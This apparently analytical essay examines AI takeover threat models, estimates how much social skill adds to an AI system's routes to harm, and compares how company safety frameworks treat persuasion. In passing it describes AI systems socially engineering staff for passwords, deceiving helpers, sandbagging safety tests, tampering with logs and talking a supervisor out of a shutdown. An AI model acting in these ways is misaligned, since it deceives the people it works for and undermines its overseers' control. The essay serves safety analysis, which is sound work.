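A machine that has social skills but doesn't need them can use whichever method is easier at each step, social or technical, and switch when one fails. It might persuade an employee to give it a password, then use software to do the rest. The security team would see a login with a valid password, the employee's manager would see a helpful assistant, and neither would have a reason to contact the other. A change of method may be the clearest warning, as when Claude Mythos 5 got stuck on a technical task and started researching the maintainers of a software project. Defenders have to protect both people and computers, because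 the machine can target whichever they neglect. Today's leading systems fit this threat model best, since they learned a great deal about people before anyone gave them a task.

### How much social skill adds

Suppose a machine has two independent routes to its goal. The route through people succeeds 20% of the time and the technical route 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.28

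Without social skill, the machine has only the technical route, which has a 10% chance of working. Social skill therefore adds 18 percentage points, rather than the social route's full 20, because both routes would have worked in 2% of cases. If the technical route also has a step that requires social skill, such as getting a technician to install a part, a machine without social skill has no chance.

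These figures only illustrate how much depends on the threat model, and nobody has measured either one. Removing the system's social skill removes all of the danger if every route has a social step, but leaves more than a third of it if the technical route has none. The calculation also helps to compare defences. Halving the success rate of the route through people would reduce the total from 28% to 19%, while halving that of the technical route would reduce it only to 24%. If the two rates were swapped, halving the technical route's rate would reduce the total more.

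Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because the same alert company might block both and the same careless one might leave both open. Suppose that half of all companies are careful enough to block both routes. In the other half, the routes succeed independently, 40% and 20% of the time. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.20)] = 0.26

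A second route is less useful as a backup if it shares causes of failure with the first, because the two tend to fail together. At one extreme, the technical route works only where the route through people would also have worked. At the other, the two never work in the same case, perhaps because companies guard either their computers or their staff well, but not both.

| How the routes are related | Chance with social skill | Chance without it | Points added by social skill |
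|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 10% | 18 |
| Half of companies block both | 26% | 10% | 16 |
| Technical route works only where the other would | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Never both in the same case | 30% | 10% | 20 |

Trying one route can also affect the other. If everyone who refuses the machine also raises an alarm that blocks the technical route, a machine that approaches people first succeeds 20% of the time instead of 28%. But money from willing customers could buy the computers the technical route requires.

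### Where the published scenarios fit

Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, has argued for considering several routes to an AI catastrophe. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he notes that most discussion had followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The chapter that the post introduces treats the parts of that story as separate questions. An AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy in several ways, it might turn against humanity at different points, and there might be one AI or many. Any of several combinations of these possibilities could end in disaster.

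Sotala also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe. A fairly narrow system could develop the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe well before superintelligence. A machine that was very bad at dealing with people but exceptional at one dangerous technical task might therefore have a major advantage with no prospect of a decisive one.

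People have a more active part in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), which describes four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage. In one, AIs make up a growing share of the economy, and people have more and more reason to develop them and turn over control to them. The AIs don't have to persuade anyone, because the profits are enough of an incentive. Sotala adds that the routes can combine, since an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power this way might then find a way to become far more powerful. Social skill therefore matters on only some of his routes.

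In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigns probabilities to a series of premises, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to happen. One premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy as examples. A system needs to excel at only some of these, so a poor persuader could still be dangerous on Carlsmith's account. Other premises are that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power, and that their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.

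Carlsmith's premises and Sotala's alternatives are compatible, because one premise can be true in several ways. Suppose the 28% in the sum is the chance that power-seeking succeeds once a system attempts it, and the other premises have a combined chance of 20%. The overall chance is then 5.6%. Without social skill, the chance of success falls to 10% and the overall chance to 2%. Removing social skill makes power-seeking less likely to succeed, but it is no reason to doubt that systems would attempt it.

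*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Carlsmith among the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. But Carlsmith writes that he focuses less than some others on extremely rapid gains in capability, or on a single actor dominating the world. In a slow takeover, the systems would have to work alongside people for years without alarming them, so social skill would probably matter more than in a rapid one.

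In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it. Sable gets people to do its work by paying or deceiving them, until machines can replace them. Social skill is therefore very useful to it early on and unnecessary later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can foresee losing to a superintelligence without foreseeing its moves, just as a beginner can foresee losing to a strong chess program, so they do not present the story as a forecast of the steps. Showing that Sable could not have fooled its helpers would not refute their conclusion, since they would expect a superintelligence to find another way. Their argument depends on the gap in ability being as decisive in the world as it is in chess, which Hanania and Davis doubt.

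In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe without a hostile machine, in which people lose their influence over the systems that run society through ordinary trends and incentives. They argue that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. A company might replace its buyers with a program because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might let another program decide benefit claims because it is cheaper. In both cases, people would hand over control without a machine asking them to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose paid work, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining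 event.

This scenario does not fit any of the three threat models, because no machine in it has a plan. Social skill could still matter, because a program that deals patiently with customers can take over more jobs than one that can't. Better social skill might therefore speed up the handover even if every program were honest. The warning signs would appear in wage statistics and in the number of decisions that no person reviews. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation, and ways of strengthening human influence. Testing models for manipulation would not help much, since a model could pass every test and still take someone's job.

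*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did some essential work, they would keep the power that comes from being able to stop working.

### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions each one requires. The companies disagree about whether persuasion is one of these capabilities.

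OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria:

1. Someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
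2. Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely tracks the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, so that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

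OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. An October 2026 revision of the Model Spec made human agency one of five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions.

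OpenAI doesn't apply each of the five criteria to persuasion, but the experiments suggest which ones it might not meet. Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in opinion hardly predicted whether people would sign a petition, so a test of opinions may not track the potential for harm. The effects on opinion also faded within months, which makes them look remediable. That reasoning works for a public campaign, but not for a technician who connects a dangerous machine to a network, because changing his mind the next morning would be too late to undo the harm.

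OpenAI's framework still covers dealings with people in its Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into granting access or revealing secrets. Here persuasion is an optional step in a technical plan, as it is for a machine that has social skills but does not need them.

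The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is no longer even a Research Category. He had thought its inclusion was one of the very good things about the first version. He also thinks a company is doomed if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail. He is surely right about a superintelligence, whose moves people would be least able to describe, but a company still has to choose something specific to measure. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was less critical, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators, or dealing with it through existing measures.

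OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing criteria to rate its Astra model.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably lead to severe additional harm. The company calls the level exploratory because research is at an early stage. It advises against security measures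 that would greatly slow innovation, arguing that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

Those grounds apply better to mass influence than to private persuasion. Journalists can expose a campaign over several weeks, but they can't answer a message that only one engineer has seen. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. A model that manipulated its own overseers would come under misalignment, where the company looks for stealth and situational awareness. A model meets that threshold when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It could meet the threshold by tampering with logs, without persuading anybody.

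A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of manipulation involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) has since described its method. Researchers measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the participant to a model that steers explicitly, a model that steers less explicitly, or a comparison without AI. They then measure the attitude again and observe what the participant does. They record how often the model attempts manipulation and how well it works.

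Anthropic organises its policy around regular reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for Risk Reports, external review of them, and a roadmap for safety work. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticised companies' earlier frameworks because none comprehensively covered the four main risks in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which include harmful manipulation. The article gave Anthropic's policy as an example of incomplete coverage but did not single out persuasion as the gap. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since the code appeared.

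The code may matter more than the differences between the frameworks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that providers must always assess harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the signatories. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation under the code even though it has removed persuasion from its own framework.

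But a machine that talked its supervisor out of switching it off could fall under either of two categories in the code, harmful manipulation or loss of control. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, is based largely on the code. It counts attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers as harmful manipulation, and puts deception and power-seeking by the model itself under loss of control. A company with a separate team for each category would have to make sure that one of them tested for this kind of persuasion.

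### What a low persuasion score leaves open

Suppose a company has a new model talk to several hundred strangers and finds that it barely changes their minds. This would be very good news if every route to harm required influencing people. In other threat models, how reassuring the result is depends on the technical route to harm and on how far the company can trust the test.

Take the two independent routes from the earlier sum, and suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the model has the social skill it would need. Before the test, the chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 21%. Suppose also that the test gives a low score to 90% of models without the skill, but also to 30% of models with it. After a low score, the chance that the model has the skill is

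(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

The chance of harm falls to 16%. A perfect test could reduce it only to 10%, because the technical route would still be open.

A skilled model could get a low score for several reasons. OpenAI's framework treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways of using it. The framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would under real conditions. A model with the goal of seeming harmless would have a reason to argue badly. It would need some understanding of its testers to judge how badly, so a better manipulator might get a lower score.

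Astra's cyber capabilities are dangerous but don't depend on persuasion. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed the model at the company's highest level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A model with the same technical abilities but no ability to persuade people would meet the same threshold.

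A developer can't make a system safe simply by making it worse with people, because social ineptitude can itself be dangerous. One safeguard OpenAI lists against a misaligned model is that it consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. A system that understands people poorly can't provide that assurance. If someone told it to free up space on a company's servers, it might delete the only copy of the customers' orders because nobody had mentioned that they mattered. CNA reports that under the revised Model Spec, OpenAI wants models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. But the better a model understands people, the more easily it can manipulate them, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's worry.

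Other safeguards on OpenAI's list do not depend on how socially skilled the system is. A system can't do harm if its design denies it the necessary permissions and output channels. Such limits are hard to maintain for an agent that has to order wire and answer email.

Testers could learn more about the threat models by giving an agent the same task with and without a way to contact people. The difference between its success rates would estimate the value of social contact for that task. If the agent did equally well in both conditions, it had a route that didn't need people. If it succeeded only when it could contact someone, every route it found needed people, though a more capable agent might find one that didn't. The testers would have to use simulated people or volunteers and block the agent's access to everyone else.
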